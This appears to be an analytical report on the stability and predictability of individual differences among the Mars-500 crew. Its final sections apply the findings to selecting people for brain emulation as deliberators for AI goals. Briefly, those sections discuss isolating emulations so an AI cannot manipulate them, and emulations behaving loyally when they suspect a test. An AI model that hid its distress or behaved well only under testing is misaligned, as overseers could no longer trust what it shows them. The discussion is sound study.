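To test whether the differences were stable, Basner and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each of the 16 weekly self-report measures. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

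The between-person variance measures how far the men's averages lie from one another, and the within-person variance measures how far each man's weekly scores vary around his own average. Suppose three men average 10, 20 and 30 on a stress scale, which gives a between-person variance of 100. If each man's weekly scores have a standard deviation of 10, the within-person variance is also 100 and the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 5, the within-person variance is 25 and the ICC rises to 0.8.

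The ICC was 0.788 for mental fatigue, 0.701 for total mood disturbance, 0.679 for depressive symptoms and 0.669 for stress. Basner and colleagues call values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". The average over all 16 measures was 0.55, so a little more than half of the variation came from stable differences between the men.

The ICCs for workload (0.211) and the mood questionnaire's depression score (0.251) were much lower. The depression inventory had an ICC of 0.679. Some difference between the two forms is natural because they cover different lengths of time, but a reader who saw only the mood questionnaire would conclude that low mood came and went.

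An average of 0.55 is also unremarkable. *Health-relevant personality traits are associated with measures of health, well-being, stress* studied employees who answered the same 11 questions repeatedly, and found that a person's typical way of responding explained between 34% of the variation (for workload) and 67% (for social support). Those employees were not confined, so a high ICC in Mars-500 may also reflect how the men always answer such questions, and not necessarily a reaction to confinement.

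### Why 74 weeks do not make up for six men

The Pennsylvania team collected 444 of each weekly form, which sounds like plenty. But an ICC compares people, and there were only six. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, describe a standard way to calculate the uncertainty:

$$F = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}{1 - \text{ICC}}, \qquad \text{limit} = \frac{F/F_q - 1}{F/F_q + k - 1}$$

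Here k is the number of measurements per person, and F_q is a percentile of the F distribution, a reference curve that depends on the number of people and measurements. The 97.5th percentile gives the lower limit of the 95% interval and the 2.5th gives the upper. For an ICC of 0.55 and 74 weeks, F is about 91.4. With six men, the two percentiles are 2.59 and 0.166, so the limits are 0.32 and 0.88. On the scale that Basner and colleagues use, the interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect".

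The next table applies the formula to other imaginary studies with the same ICC.

| Study | Forms collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people, 10 weeks | 60 | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| 6 people, 74 weeks | 444 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 6 people, unlimited weeks | Unlimited | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 30 people, 10 weeks | 300 | 0.42 to 0.70 |

After 74 weeks, more forms from the same six men would have added almost nothing, because they would have made each man's average more precise but the spread between men would still have been estimated from six averages. Thirty people filling in ten forms each would have given a much narrower interval with fewer forms in total.

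Even the interval from 0.32 to 0.88 is optimistic. The basic model assumes that researchers pick people at random from a population, that people's true scores follow a bell curve, and that the errors in different measurements are independent (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). But space agencies chose the Mars-500 crew by screening, and the depression scores don't resemble a bell curve, since five men scored at or near zero and one scored far higher.

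The weeks were not independent either, because a man who feels low this week will probably feel low next week. A bad spell of four months would fill about 17 weekly forms, which the formula would count as 17 separate pieces of evidence that he differs from his crewmates. Basner and colleagues' significance tests don't remove the problem. All 16 measures differed between the men at P < 0.0001, but this means only that these six men's averages were further apart than weekly noise would explain.

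Small groups can make an ICC look too low. *How many athletes are enough?*, a paper on fitness tests, simulated groups of eight and found that their estimates were on average about 0.05 too low when the true value was between 0.6 and 0.8. The true figure for men like the Mars-500 crew could well be higher than 0.55, but six men are too few to tell.

The same goes for the finding that two of the six were unaffected. If each man's outcome was independent of the others', two out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%. The outcomes were probably not independent, since one man's bad mood can affect another's, and this adds to the uncertainty. The count is also debatable. If c's tiredness and stress are treated as distress, only one man was unaffected, and the range becomes 0.4% to 64%. It could also be argued that a's daytime sleep was harmless napping, which would make the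 count three and the range 12% to 88%. An agency therefore can't learn from Mars-500 whether people who stay well for 17 months are rare or common.

### How one man can produce a high ICC

A high ICC can arise because each of the six men had his own steady level, or because five men were almost identical and the sixth was very different. The published averages and standard errors are detailed enough to recalculate the ICC without the most extreme man. The recalculated values for all six men differ slightly from the published ones because the published averages are rounded.

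| Measure | ICC, all six men | Man left out | ICC, other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 0.70 | e | 0.16 |
| Errors on the attention test | 0.75 | f | 0.15 |
| Total mood disturbance | 0.69 | e | 0.63 |
| Stress | 0.66 | e | 0.69 |

Without e, the ICC for depressive symptoms falls almost to zero from the published 0.679, although rounding makes the new figure imprecise and it could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.45. The published figure therefore mostly reflects how e differed from everyone else. Similarly, the ICC for the attention test mostly reflects how f differed from the other five men, who were hard to tell apart.

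The results for stress and total mood disturbance are much more robust. Stress ratings were above 20 for c, e and f and close to zero for a, b and d, so no single man accounts for the result. But man a put the stress marker at zero every week, and ratings that never vary raise the ICC whether or not he was truly calm.

### Whether the differences appeared early and persisted

Basner and colleagues state in both papers that the problems appeared early and continued unabated. The ICC can't establish this, because it ignores the order of the weeks. The team relied on cumulative graphs, in which each man's line rises by his latest score. They make steady differences easy to see, but they make changes look small, because each new week adds little to a total built up over many weeks.

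In the quarterly figures in the Basner supplement, the order of the men on the attention test, from fewest errors to most, was practically the same in the last quarter as in the first, when crew members c and d were tied. Crew member f made far more errors than the others from the beginning.

The differences in sleep were less stable. In the first quarter e slept least, at 6.61 hours a day, but in the last he slept 7.89 hours, almost exactly as much as d. Anyone ranking the crew after 130 days would have picked the wrong man as the one with the lasting sleep shortage. The order of the men's sleep quality ratings also changed. Crew member a started with the third-worst ratings and finished with the best, while e replaced f as the man who rated his sleep worst.

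Two of the main disturbances also grew considerably. Crew member b's near-25-hour cycle became dominant only after the first quarter, and e's depressive symptoms roughly doubled in the second half. The claim of early and lasting differences fits d and f well, but it is too strong for the whole crew. This matters because Basner and colleagues suggest that much shorter trials might reveal a person's weaknesses. A four-month trial would have shown f's lapses and probably b's late nights, but it would have understated e's low mood.

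### Role, cabin, friendship and habit

Even a difference that lasted unchanged for all 520 days could have come from something constant in a man's surroundings. Biologists face the same problem in studies of animal behaviour, where they call the ICC "repeatability". In *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, Wilson (2018) stresses that the ICC does not show why individuals differ. For example, if animals seldom leave their own patch of a varied habitat, those on rich patches will differ consistently from those on poor ones, even if the animals themselves are alike. Some researchers call this "pseudo-repeatability". Wilson does not consider it an error, because the animals do differ, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how an animal would behave after a move. An agency choosing a crew for its next mission likewise wants to know how people will behave in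 new surroundings.

The men had different jobs throughout the mission, so nobody can separate the effect of a job, such as commander, from the effect of the man who held it. Smaller duties, such as running the tests of Belavý and colleagues, also differed. Basner and colleagues state that the differences in activity and sleep were unrelated to roles, responsibilities or workload ratings. They publish no analysis to support this, and could hardly have published one about roles without identifying the men.

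Average stress and average workload ratings were strongly correlated across the six men (about 0.93). The three with the highest average workload ratings, f (50.3), e (43.2) and c (42.7), were also the three who reported stress, tiredness and mental fatigue. The other three rated their workload between 18.5 and 30.1 and reported almost no stress. Heavier duties may have worn three of the men down. Strained men may also find the same work heavier, or these three may just have been more willing to move a marker away from zero. Only the first explanation would attribute the difference to the men's situation, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which is right.

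A man's cabin could have a similar effect. If he slept beside a noisy pump for 17 months, he would look like a poor sleeper by nature. The cabin might help explain f's insomnia in particular, but neither paper describes the noise or light in each cabin.

Friendships lasted too, and c and d remained one of the stronger pairs in the daily graphs of Johannes and colleagues. So c's steady good mood could have come from having d to talk to rather than from his temperament, in which case it might not have lasted in a crew without d.

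Habits of answering are the easiest of these explanations to demonstrate, because the men rated their tiredness in more than one way each week. Crew member f rated himself 42.3 out of 100 for tiredness by marking a line, but only 1.4 for fatigue by rating adjectives. For c the figures were 41.8 and 3.2. The men rated the adjectives only in the morning and marked the line in the evening as well, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Both men seem to have been willing to mark the middle of a line but reluctant to tick words such as "exhausted". Crew member b gave almost the same answers about confusion for 74 weeks. He averaged 13.2, nearly as much as e, with a standard error of only 0.3, and real confusion would probably have varied more.

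The best-supported individual differences are d's high activity, f's short sleep and frequent lapses, and b's drifting sleep, because they come from wrist recordings and reaction times rather than questionnaires. Even these differences could depend on the chamber, since its dim lighting probably caused b's drift in part.

### Evidence that could separate trait from situation

Measurements from ordinary life would help most in telling lasting traits from reactions to confinement, but Mars-500 had almost none. If f also lapsed often when well rested at home, his errors would reflect a lasting trait rather than a reaction to confinement. Research on sleep loss has also had trouble separating people's usual performance from their response to stress. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* reports that people who did badly on an attention test during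 one sleepless spell also did badly in the next. But the ICC fell once the researchers allowed for how well each person performed before losing sleep, so part of the apparent vulnerability to sleep loss was the person's usual level of performance.

That study also included a second exposure, which was what Mars-500 most lacked. *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* extends the approach to much longer gaps between exposures than the one to six weeks usual in earlier experiments. The differences it examines are large. About a third of healthy adults perform much worse after even moderate sleep loss, while another third show few or no deficits after severe loss.

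*Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* describes a study of how twins performed after a night or more without sleep. Differences between pairs accounted for 56.2% of the variation among identical twins, but only 14.5% among fraternal twins. Identical twins thus resembled each other far more closely, which suggests a large inherited component. This makes it more plausible that f's lapses came partly from a lasting vulnerability. The twin study doesn't show whether differences in stress, low mood or conflict also last, and the Mars-500 team cites no comparable experiments on them.

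To separate the effect of a man's traits from that of his crewmates and job, researchers would have to confine the same people twice, with different crewmates and different jobs. If a man's stress stayed high in both crews, that would considerably strengthen the trait explanation. According to *When people start getting real*, each campaign at NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog repeats the same 45-day mission four times with a different crew. This adds participants and shows how much crews differ under the same conditions, but it can't separate a person's effect from his crewmates' unless someone takes part twice. The same study has crewmates rate one another's skills at living in a group, which reduces the reliance on self-reports.

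Existing data may allow a partial test. For more than two weeks around the simulated landing, the crew lived as two separate groups of three, and those in the lander also had different sleeping places and tasks. The Pennsylvania team could use its wrist recordings to compare each man's sleep in those weeks with his sleep before and after. If f slept normally while half the crew was away, his insomnia would seem much more likely to have come from his surroundings.

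## Predicting who will tolerate long confinement

All six men had passed medical and psychological selection before they entered the chamber, and all six stayed to the end. But four of them slept badly, drifted from the common schedule, lapsed in attention or felt low. Basner and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for behavioural, psychological or biological markers that predict how a person will react to confinement.

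### How the agencies chose the crew

ESA recruited its volunteers in two rounds. In the first call, it promised a procedure like its astronaut selection, but with more weight on psychological factors and stress resistance than on physical fitness. More than 5,600 people applied, and 32 of them came to the European Astronaut Centre in Cologne in May 2008. According to ESA, they had a medical examination, a psychological test that the German space agency DLR also uses to select pilots, and an interview with a panel of five. Henning Soll, a DLR psychologist on the panel, said it was looking for robust, emotionally stable team workers, but also had to combine different personalities into the best possible group. Some candidates may therefore have been chosen or rejected because of how they fitted in with the others.

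That round supplied the Europeans for the 105-day confinement, according to ESA's *Final European crewmembers announced for human Mars mission simulation* (2009). ESA issued a separate call for the 520-day crew, so the figure of 5,600 applicants does not apply to that crew's two Europeans. According to SpaceRef, candidates in the second call had to be 20 to 50 years old, motivated, healthy and no taller than 185 cm. They also had to speak English or Russian and have worked in medicine, biology or certain branches of engineering. Four Europeans trained for the two places.

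Much less is public about how Russia and China chose their men. The Mail & Guardian reported that Mark Belakovsky, the Russian head of the project, wanted healthy professionals who were "intellectually tough". An official responsible for selecting cosmonauts sat on ESA's 2008 panel, so the agencies may have shared some methods. But each agency screened its own men, and Basner and colleagues could not tell how comparable the procedures were. The agencies do not appear to have published the men's scores, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, e had looked less stable than d.

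### Personality, coping and values

Even with published scores, successful selection would make a useful trait look less useful than it is. If an agency accepts only emotionally stable people, those it accepts differ little in stability, and the remaining differences predict less. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here r is the correlation between the trait and coping among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among those selected, and u is the spread of the trait among those selected divided by its spread among all applicants. If r is 0.5 and selection halves the spread, r′ is 0.28. A study would need about 100 people, or 17 crews of six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Running those crews one after another for 520 days each would take 24 years.

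With a single crew, chance findings are hard to avoid. There are 15 ways to pick two men out of six, so a test unrelated to coping would have a 1 in 15 chance of giving c and d the two highest scores, and the same chance of giving them the two lowest. Gro Sandal's questionnaire on the crew's values had ten scales. If those scales were independent of one another and unrelated to coping, the chance that at least one would separate c and d from the others in this way would be about 76%.

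Several teams studied the men's personalities. Sandal tracked their coping and values, but her published findings describe how the crew changed, not which man would cope. Kuznetsova and colleagues studied psychological stability retrospectively, so their work can suggest a predictor but cannot test one. Another possible predictor is locus of control, which is how far someone believes that events depend on his own actions. *Personality and Stress during Communication Delays in Simulated Spaceflight Missions*, by Shirshekar, Wheeler and Li, cites a review that counts an internal locus of control among the components of resilience. It also mentions a 2015 study of locus of control in the Mars-500 crew, by Solcova and Vinokhodova, as one of the few in spaceflight research. A trait that looked important in that crew would still need testing in many others.

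A later questionnaire suggests that selection had not made the men's experiences very similar. For *Stress-Related Growth in Two Challenging Conditions*, Solcova and Tavel (2017) asked the six men in February 2012, three months after the hatch opened, about 50 possible benefits of the experiment, such as learning to help others. Their scores ranged from 15 to 71 out of 100. Eight unscreened guests on a 38-day voyage across the Indian Ocean had almost the same spread, from 18 to 72. The scale measures what people believe they gained, not how well they coped, so a man who had a hard time might report more growth than one who found the mission easy.

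Some researchers use computer models because there are so few real crews to study. Space.com's *Not all alphas* reports that a team at the Stevens Institute of Technology simulated crews on a 500-day Mars mission and found that those with a wider mix of personalities did better under pressure. The result depends on the team's rules for how each personality reacts, and Mars-500 was too small to establish those rules. It also concerns the make-up of a whole crew, so an agency could not have used it to predict which of six candidates would become depressed.

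### Genes and sleep-loss tests

The biological case for prediction is mainly that people differ consistently in how badly lost sleep affects them, and that these differences are partly inherited. Basner and colleagues (2013) cite work on two candidate genes. One study linked a variant of PER3, a body-clock gene, to sleep structure and waking performance. Another linked DQB1*0602, a variant of an immune-system gene, to differences in sleep, sleepiness and fatigue.

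Practical obstacles kept the team from testing either gene on the crew, so nobody knows whether b or f carried a relevant variant.

A gene variant can be linked to vulnerability to sleep loss and still predict poorly which individuals are vulnerable. Suppose that a third of candidates are vulnerable, and that 30% of the vulnerable and 20% of the others carry a particular gene variant. About 43% of carriers would then be vulnerable, compared with 30% of non-carriers. An agency that rejected every carrier would turn away more resilient candidates than vulnerable ones, and would still accept 70% of the vulnerable candidates.

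NASA's recent work uses biological measurements to describe how people react to isolation. *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments (APEX) Standardized Suite* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common set of questionnaires, performance tests and physiological markers for isolated teams. It names no gene or hormone that predicted who would struggle, and no genetic test appears ready for choosing crews.

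Testing the behaviour itself is more promising. An agency could restrict candidates' sleep for several nights and measure their attention. This would take days instead of months, and candidates who did badly would probably do badly again. Such a test might have identified f as prone to lapses, whether they came from lost sleep or naturally slow reactions, if he had also taken it when rested. It would not have helped predict e's mood.

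### A shorter trial confinement

Basner and colleagues suggest that a shorter trial might be enough to predict who will tolerate long confinement. The 520-day data allow a rough check, by comparing how the six men ranked in the first 130 days and the last 130. The rank correlation was 0.99 for errors on the attention test (1 would mean an identical order), but only 0.6 for hours of sleep and for ratings of sleep quality. With six men, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

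Some problems would have appeared much sooner. After 16 days, crew member b was already falling asleep later than 4:00, so a trial of a few weeks might have revealed his sleep problem if it had given him the same dim rooms and freedom to leave his lamps on.

The 105-day pilot can show whether 105 days are enough to produce strain, but not whether a man's early reactions predict his later ones, because different men took part in it. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* summarises the pilot's effects as limited, with no change in the crew's reported stress or sleep patterns and no acute inflammation. However, Zivi and colleagues describe a link between higher cortisol and poorer sleep in that crew, and the men's ability to switch between tasks declined, as it later did in the 520-day crew.

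The 105-day pilot's group results could also have hidden one man in difficulty, just as the 520-day crew's low average for depressive symptoms hid crewmember e's. So the pilot doesn't show that all six of its men coped well, or that a 105-day trial would miss someone vulnerable. It does suggest that an agency running such a trial should look at each candidate's results and compare them with measurements from his ordinary life.

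Even with better measurements, a short trial would not expose candidates to the months of a long mission when nothing is about to change. Candidates in a 30-day trial would start almost as close to the end as the 520-day crew was when its activity recovered. They would also be competing for a place, which would give them a strong reason to hide low mood.

### Individual differences in other confinements

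China's 180-day experiment in 2016, known as CELSS, offers the closest comparison because its researchers published results for each person. They chose three men and one woman from 2,110 candidates. The four lived in sealed modules in Shenzhen with greenhouses that supplied about 70% of their food. All of them finished, but one man, subject C, was under much more strain than the rest:

| Average during the confinement | Subject C | The other three |
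|---|---|---|
| Total stress | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Anxiety | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Negative emotions | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Video recordings supported his answers. He made more nervous gestures than anyone else in the crew, especially in the first month, and interacted least with the others. This supports the idea that a short trial can reveal strain. His stress and anxiety fell after the experiment, so the strain does not seem to have lasted.

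Subject C had also stood out before confinement began. His aerobic fitness was "very poor" for his age, and he had the highest levels of cortisol and of a blood marker of inflammation. Basner and colleagues hope to find early signs like these, but the evidence is weak. In a group of four, any unrelated measurement has a 1 in 4 chance of being highest in the person who later struggles, and the researchers took dozens of measurements. His high cortisol may also have been normal for him.

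CELSS also shows that crew members can differ widely even after strict selection. Its organisers had more than 500 candidates for each place, yet one of the people they chose reported about twice as much stress as the others. The same paper notes that one man in the 520-day Mars-500 crew lost 21 kg, while the other five lost between 1 and 11 kg.

Bell, Miller and colleagues pooled NASA data from a much larger group of 121 people in 40 teams. The group included astronauts who spent 150 to 350 days in space and volunteers who spent 45 to 240 days in confinement on the ground. None had a clinically elevated depression score. If the 121 cases were independent, the true rate of such scores would probably be below about 3%. Serious depression seems to be rare among people who pass selection, so it is very hard to learn what predicts it.

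The 520-day crew stayed inside for more than twice as long as any ground team in that sample. Crew member e's symptoms roughly doubled after day 260, by which time even the longest of those confinements would have ended. The NASA results are therefore of little use for predicting who will cope for eight months and then decline.

Stress and negative feelings varied widely between people, but appeared to depend more on stressful events than on time in isolation. If so, selection can only partly predict how a person will react, because nobody can foresee a broken machine, bad news from home or a quarrel. The summary gives no individual scores, but a sample of 121 is large enough to test modest predictors if NASA can match people's results with their selection scores.

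Other long confinements have so far revealed little about who will tolerate it. HI-SEAS, a habitat on a Hawaiian volcano, has housed crews of six for up to a year, but a study of three of its missions tracked how stress changed over time and did not try to predict it. SIRIUS-19 had only six participants, again too few to test a predictor, and no individual results from SIRIUS-23 appear to have been published.

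NASA's CHAPEA missions in Houston each confined four volunteers for 378 days. The first began on 25 June 2023, according to *NASA's 1st year-long mock Mars mission wraps up in Houston* (2024). The second ended on 31 October 2026, and Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026) says two weeks of debriefing were to follow. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes the second crew living without windows or real-time calls with family or friends. Neither mission appears to have produced published measurements of how each volunteer coped. Such measurements could show whether the wide differences among Mars-500 crew members recur over a year, but eight people are probably too few to identify the causes.

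### What a selector could foresee today

Screening could probably have predicted two of the Mars-500 crew's problems. A sleep-loss test might have revealed crew member f's lapses of attention, and a month of wrist recordings at home might have shown how late crew member b stayed up. Even without predicting b's late nights, organisers could have reduced their effect with brighter daytime lighting and a fixed schedule.

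Crew member e's low mood is much harder to predict. Basner and colleagues conclude that long missions need people with insight into their own capabilities, "biological adaptability", "environmental coping" and "mental endurance". Most of these terms describe someone who copes well, and the paper includes no test for identifying such people beforehand. Interviews and questionnaires can exclude people with obvious problems, but nobody has shown that they can rank the remaining candidates by how they will feel after a year.

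A forecast of a selected crew member's mood over 17 months is little more accurate than the average for similar people, and few groups have been confined long enough to establish that average. An agency would do better to plan for one or two members of any crew to struggle, and to measure sleep, alertness and mood often enough to identify them.

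## What the results imply for choosing people to emulate as deliberators

A space agency can accept that one or two members of a crew will struggle, because mission control can watch them and the flight has an end. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have imagined a confinement that may have neither safeguard. A computer would emulate someone's brain, perhaps very fast and in many copies, and the emulated person would think about hard questions for what felt like decades or centuries. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but as of late 2026 nobody has emulated a human brain, which has about 86 billion. The Mars-500 teams wanted to choose crews, so applying their results to emulations is this report's own inference.

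### Christiano's proposal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the most exact version of the idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding the right goals instead of the goals themselves. Christiano defines the AI's goal as whatever a particular person would settle on under very favourable conditions. His definition combines mathematical descriptions of that person's brain and of a computer with unlimited memory and speed. The emulated person can use the computer for anything, including running other emulations, and eventually gives a verdict, which the AI adopts.

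*Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short statement of the proposal, explains the motive, which is that people who face a catastrophe could leave the philosophy to someone with more time. The AI could reason about what that person would probably conclude without running the emulation, much as we can predict that most people would reject torture. Christiano offers the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he does not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

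Mars-500 bears on a problem that one reader raised in the discussion. The reader argued that someone kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend their life on one moral question might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite, and that an emulation of that person would feel the same. Entertainment might distract them or change their values, and a promise to end the run once they answered might make them dwell on their death. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would soon build an extremely pleasant place to work, and probably a community of emulated colleagues. He conceded that their values might still shift, for example once they realised their situation was hypothetical.

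Other readers still worried that a person with complete control over their surroundings could choose constant pleasure and put the question off forever. Small early choices about those surroundings could also lead the deliberation in very different directions. The first person would also have to organise a whole society and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting, which one reader thought was far too hard for anyone to do alone.

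*Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* describes a looser version, in which real emulations do a lot of work on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroscience in a short time. The computer's speed matters in this version. At 1,000 times human speed, the 520 days of Mars-500 would pass in twelve and a half hours, and a century in about five weeks.

### Selecting, testing and resetting emulations

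In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) writes about emulations mainly as workers. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, because people lose so much time to tiredness, distraction, boredom and sleep. Employers could also learn a great deal about the saved person's motives by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by inspecting the running software. They could then delete working copies before their values had time to change.

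Shulman is much more wary of altering minds. Most experimental changes would probably leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, and competition could force people to adopt changes that raise output but carry some risk of insanity. He suggests that careful selection, testing and cultivation of the first emulations might be the best protection.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts which people a competitive market would copy. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable, religious and married, and to rise early. Most emulations would be copies that end after a short task, and employers would usually copy whole teams. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries (centuries as the emulation experiences them) they could no longer compete with younger ones. He also imagines very fast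 individuals who spend a subjective lifetime building one software system, probably his closest case to a lone deliberator.

Bostrom discusses the same methods in his book *Superintelligence*. An employer might replace a tired emulation every evening with a rested saved copy, but the emulation would then forget the day, so this would not work for tasks such as writing a book. Bostrom also suggests giving any mental enhancement to a few emulations first, while unenhanced colleagues check whether it has corrupted them. The emulations could be volunteers who live in comfort, have time for sleep and recreation, and can withdraw at any time.

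Digital equivalents of drugs might also adjust motives, but *Superintelligence 22*, an online reading group's notes on that part of the book, questions whether they could do so precisely enough. One participant adds that brains are robust to hazards animals face, such as ageing and injury, but might not withstand the changes software makes possible.

### Which strains depend on a body

Some of the problems in Mars-500 should be easy to prevent in emulations. An emulation has no leg muscles to weaken, and its surroundings can be as bright as needed. In a passage of *If Uploads Come First* that *Pattern Identity* quotes, Hanson (1994) imagined fast emulations living under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. Each cycle would feel like an ordinary day to an emulation running 260 times as fast as a human brain.

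Emulation would not by itself remove the sleep problems, however. The body clock is part of the brain, so an accurate emulation of crew member b would still have it, and his sleep might drift again in a dim virtual room with a lamp he could leave on. Crew member f's insomnia is harder to predict because nobody knows what caused it. If f could be well rested on one morning, operators could save that state and start from it, but he would still have insomnia.

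Monotony seems much more likely to carry over to emulations. The men blamed their worst months partly on having nothing new to look forward to after the simulated landing. Hanson expects emulations to spend their leisure in very beautiful virtual worlds, which would be better than a windowless chamber but wouldn't solve that problem. The men became active again in the last 20 days, when the end was near. Someone told to think until they have settled a question has no end date unless the organisers set one.

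Slow replies from outside would be a far worse problem for an emulation that runs faster than a human. The longest wait for an answer during Mars-500 was nearly 25 minutes, if the published delay is the one-way figure. To keep an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed from waiting longer than that, people outside would have to reply within a second and a half. If a controller took ten minutes to think, the emulation would experience a wait of almost a week, and if the controller slept for eight hours, it would wait eleven months. The delays might lead the emulation to mistrust its controllers, as the Moscow researchers think happened with the crew and mission control in Mars-500, or it might learn to manage without help. Slowing the emulation down whenever it asks a question would solve the problem, but would sacrifice some of the speed that made it useful.

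In Christiano's version there might be no contact at all. One participant in the discussion argued that the emulated person should receive no input from the AI outside, so that the AI could not manipulate them. That precaution makes sense, but it would require isolating the person completely. The closest equivalent in Mars-500 was the week without mission control. The crew handled it well, though at least one man found it unsettling.

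Of the changes seen in the crew, withdrawal from company probably depends least on having a body. The men seem to have kept to their cabins because they had lost interest in talking and wanted to avoid quarrels, and emulated colleagues could do the same in separate virtual rooms. It is unclear whether copies of one person would get on better than six strangers. The copies would have no language barrier, but they would also have little to tell one another at first.

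### One person's weakness in every copy

In the Mars-500 crew, f had lapses, b's sleep drifted and e's mood was low. These problems never affected all six men at once, so someone was usually awake, alert and in reasonable spirits. If the lasting differences between the men came from their characters, copies of one man would all share his weakness and might show it at about the same time. Six copies of f, for example, might all have been tired together.

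A little statistics shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each person's judgement has a lasting personal bias, and that each separate attempt at a question adds some random error. If an organiser averages the verdicts of m people with n copies of each, the variance of the result is:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{mn}$$

The first term comes from people's lasting biases and the second from random error. Adding copies of the same person reduces only the second. In the men's weekly self-ratings, lasting differences between them made up 55% of the variation on average. If the same were true of judgement, averaging the verdicts of a million copies of one person would still leave 55% of the variance of a single verdict, whereas averaging one verdict from each of two people would leave 50%. With only six men, the margin of error is wide, and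 it would take between two and four different people to beat any number of copies of one.

Nobody has measured this ratio for moral or philosophical judgement, and ratings of tiredness are a poor substitute. The formula also leaves out mistakes that everyone shares, which adding more copies or more people would not remove. Whatever the ratio is, copying one person makes that person's answer more precise but does not show how far it is from other people's answers.

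Copies do have some advantages, though. Hanson notes that emulations could watch the lives of older copies in the same job and so foresee their own. If a copy of e had gone first, the other copies and the organisers would have known to expect lower spirits in the second half. And if the men's troubles came partly from their roles, cabins or companions, copies placed in different circumstances would not all suffer in the same way.

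### Candidates who hide distress

The questionnaires cannot distinguish a man who feels well from one who only says he does. An organiser who used them to choose among the six men would reject crewmember e at once and might well take crewmember a, who reported no stress. But e had been the least inclined of the six to flatter himself, and a had been among the most inclined.

Screening then makes matters worse by removing the candidates who would have warned the organisers that they were struggling. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates would struggle in long isolation, and 20 of those 50 would hide it. A screen that rejects everyone who reports distress passes 70 people. Only 20 of the 70 would struggle, which is an improvement, but all 20 would hide it.

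This is a greater fault in a deliberator than in an astronaut. Controllers can check an astronaut's docking against instruments, but there is little to check a philosophical conclusion against except the person's own account of how they reached it. A low mood may do less harm if the person reports it than if they conceal it. Crew member e's attention, at least, held up as his mood got worse.

Relying on volunteers could also distort the choice. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an earlier session of the same reading group, suggests that some egoists would agree to copying with almost no assurances because they do not identify with the copy. Such a person could honestly say that the isolation does not worry them, because they expect someone else to endure it. But the copy would be just as egoistic and would see the isolation as its own problem. A reader of Christiano's statement similarly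 feared that emulated people with selfish values would favour themselves over the humans outside.

Shulman's methods would help here, because organisers could stage situations and observe the software instead of relying on what the person says. But reading distress from a running brain model would require a better understanding of brains than anyone has now. Hanson also expects emulations in unusual circumstances to suspect a test and behave especially loyally, which would make staged situations less informative. People who are good at hiding distress would presumably also be good at behaving loyally when they suspect a test.

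### Tolerance of confinement and quality of thought

Even a perfectly honest measure of who stays well would not show how well anyone reasons through a hard problem, which is the ability that matters most in a deliberator. The published results cover only alertness and some simpler mental skills. Crew member b made the fewest errors of attention while his sleep times drifted around the clock, so a selector who followed Hanson's preference for early risers might have rejected him. Neither his alertness nor his sleep schedule shows which of the six would have thought best about a difficult moral question.

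If tolerance of long isolation is unrelated to good reasoning, requiring it would probably mean choosing a weaker reasoner. Among 100 candidates whose reasoning ability follows a bell curve, the best would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If only ten of them could tolerate long isolation, the best of those ten would on average be about 1.5 above it. That loss could be worth accepting, since a brilliant person who breaks down is no use, but it is large. It would be smaller if good reasoners tended to be more tolerant and larger if they tended to be less so, and a sample of six men is too small to show which is true.

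A calm person may also have become less flexible. Someone who has stopped changing their mind might feel content, sleep well and pass every test of attention. If Hanson is right that minds become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, this could be the usual result of a long deliberation, and the Mars-500 questionnaires were not designed to detect it.

### Contented people and their values

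The last objection concerns what the chosen people would want. The economist Bryan Caplan asks in Econlib (2016) why a market that copies only a tiny sample of humanity would not pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. According to Hanson, in *Age of Em Criticism*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander fears a further step, to emulations that attend only to their task and never socialise, rest or let their minds wander. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that cheap copying would make natural selection act on human values again, and that most emulations would come to value life even when it was hard or short.

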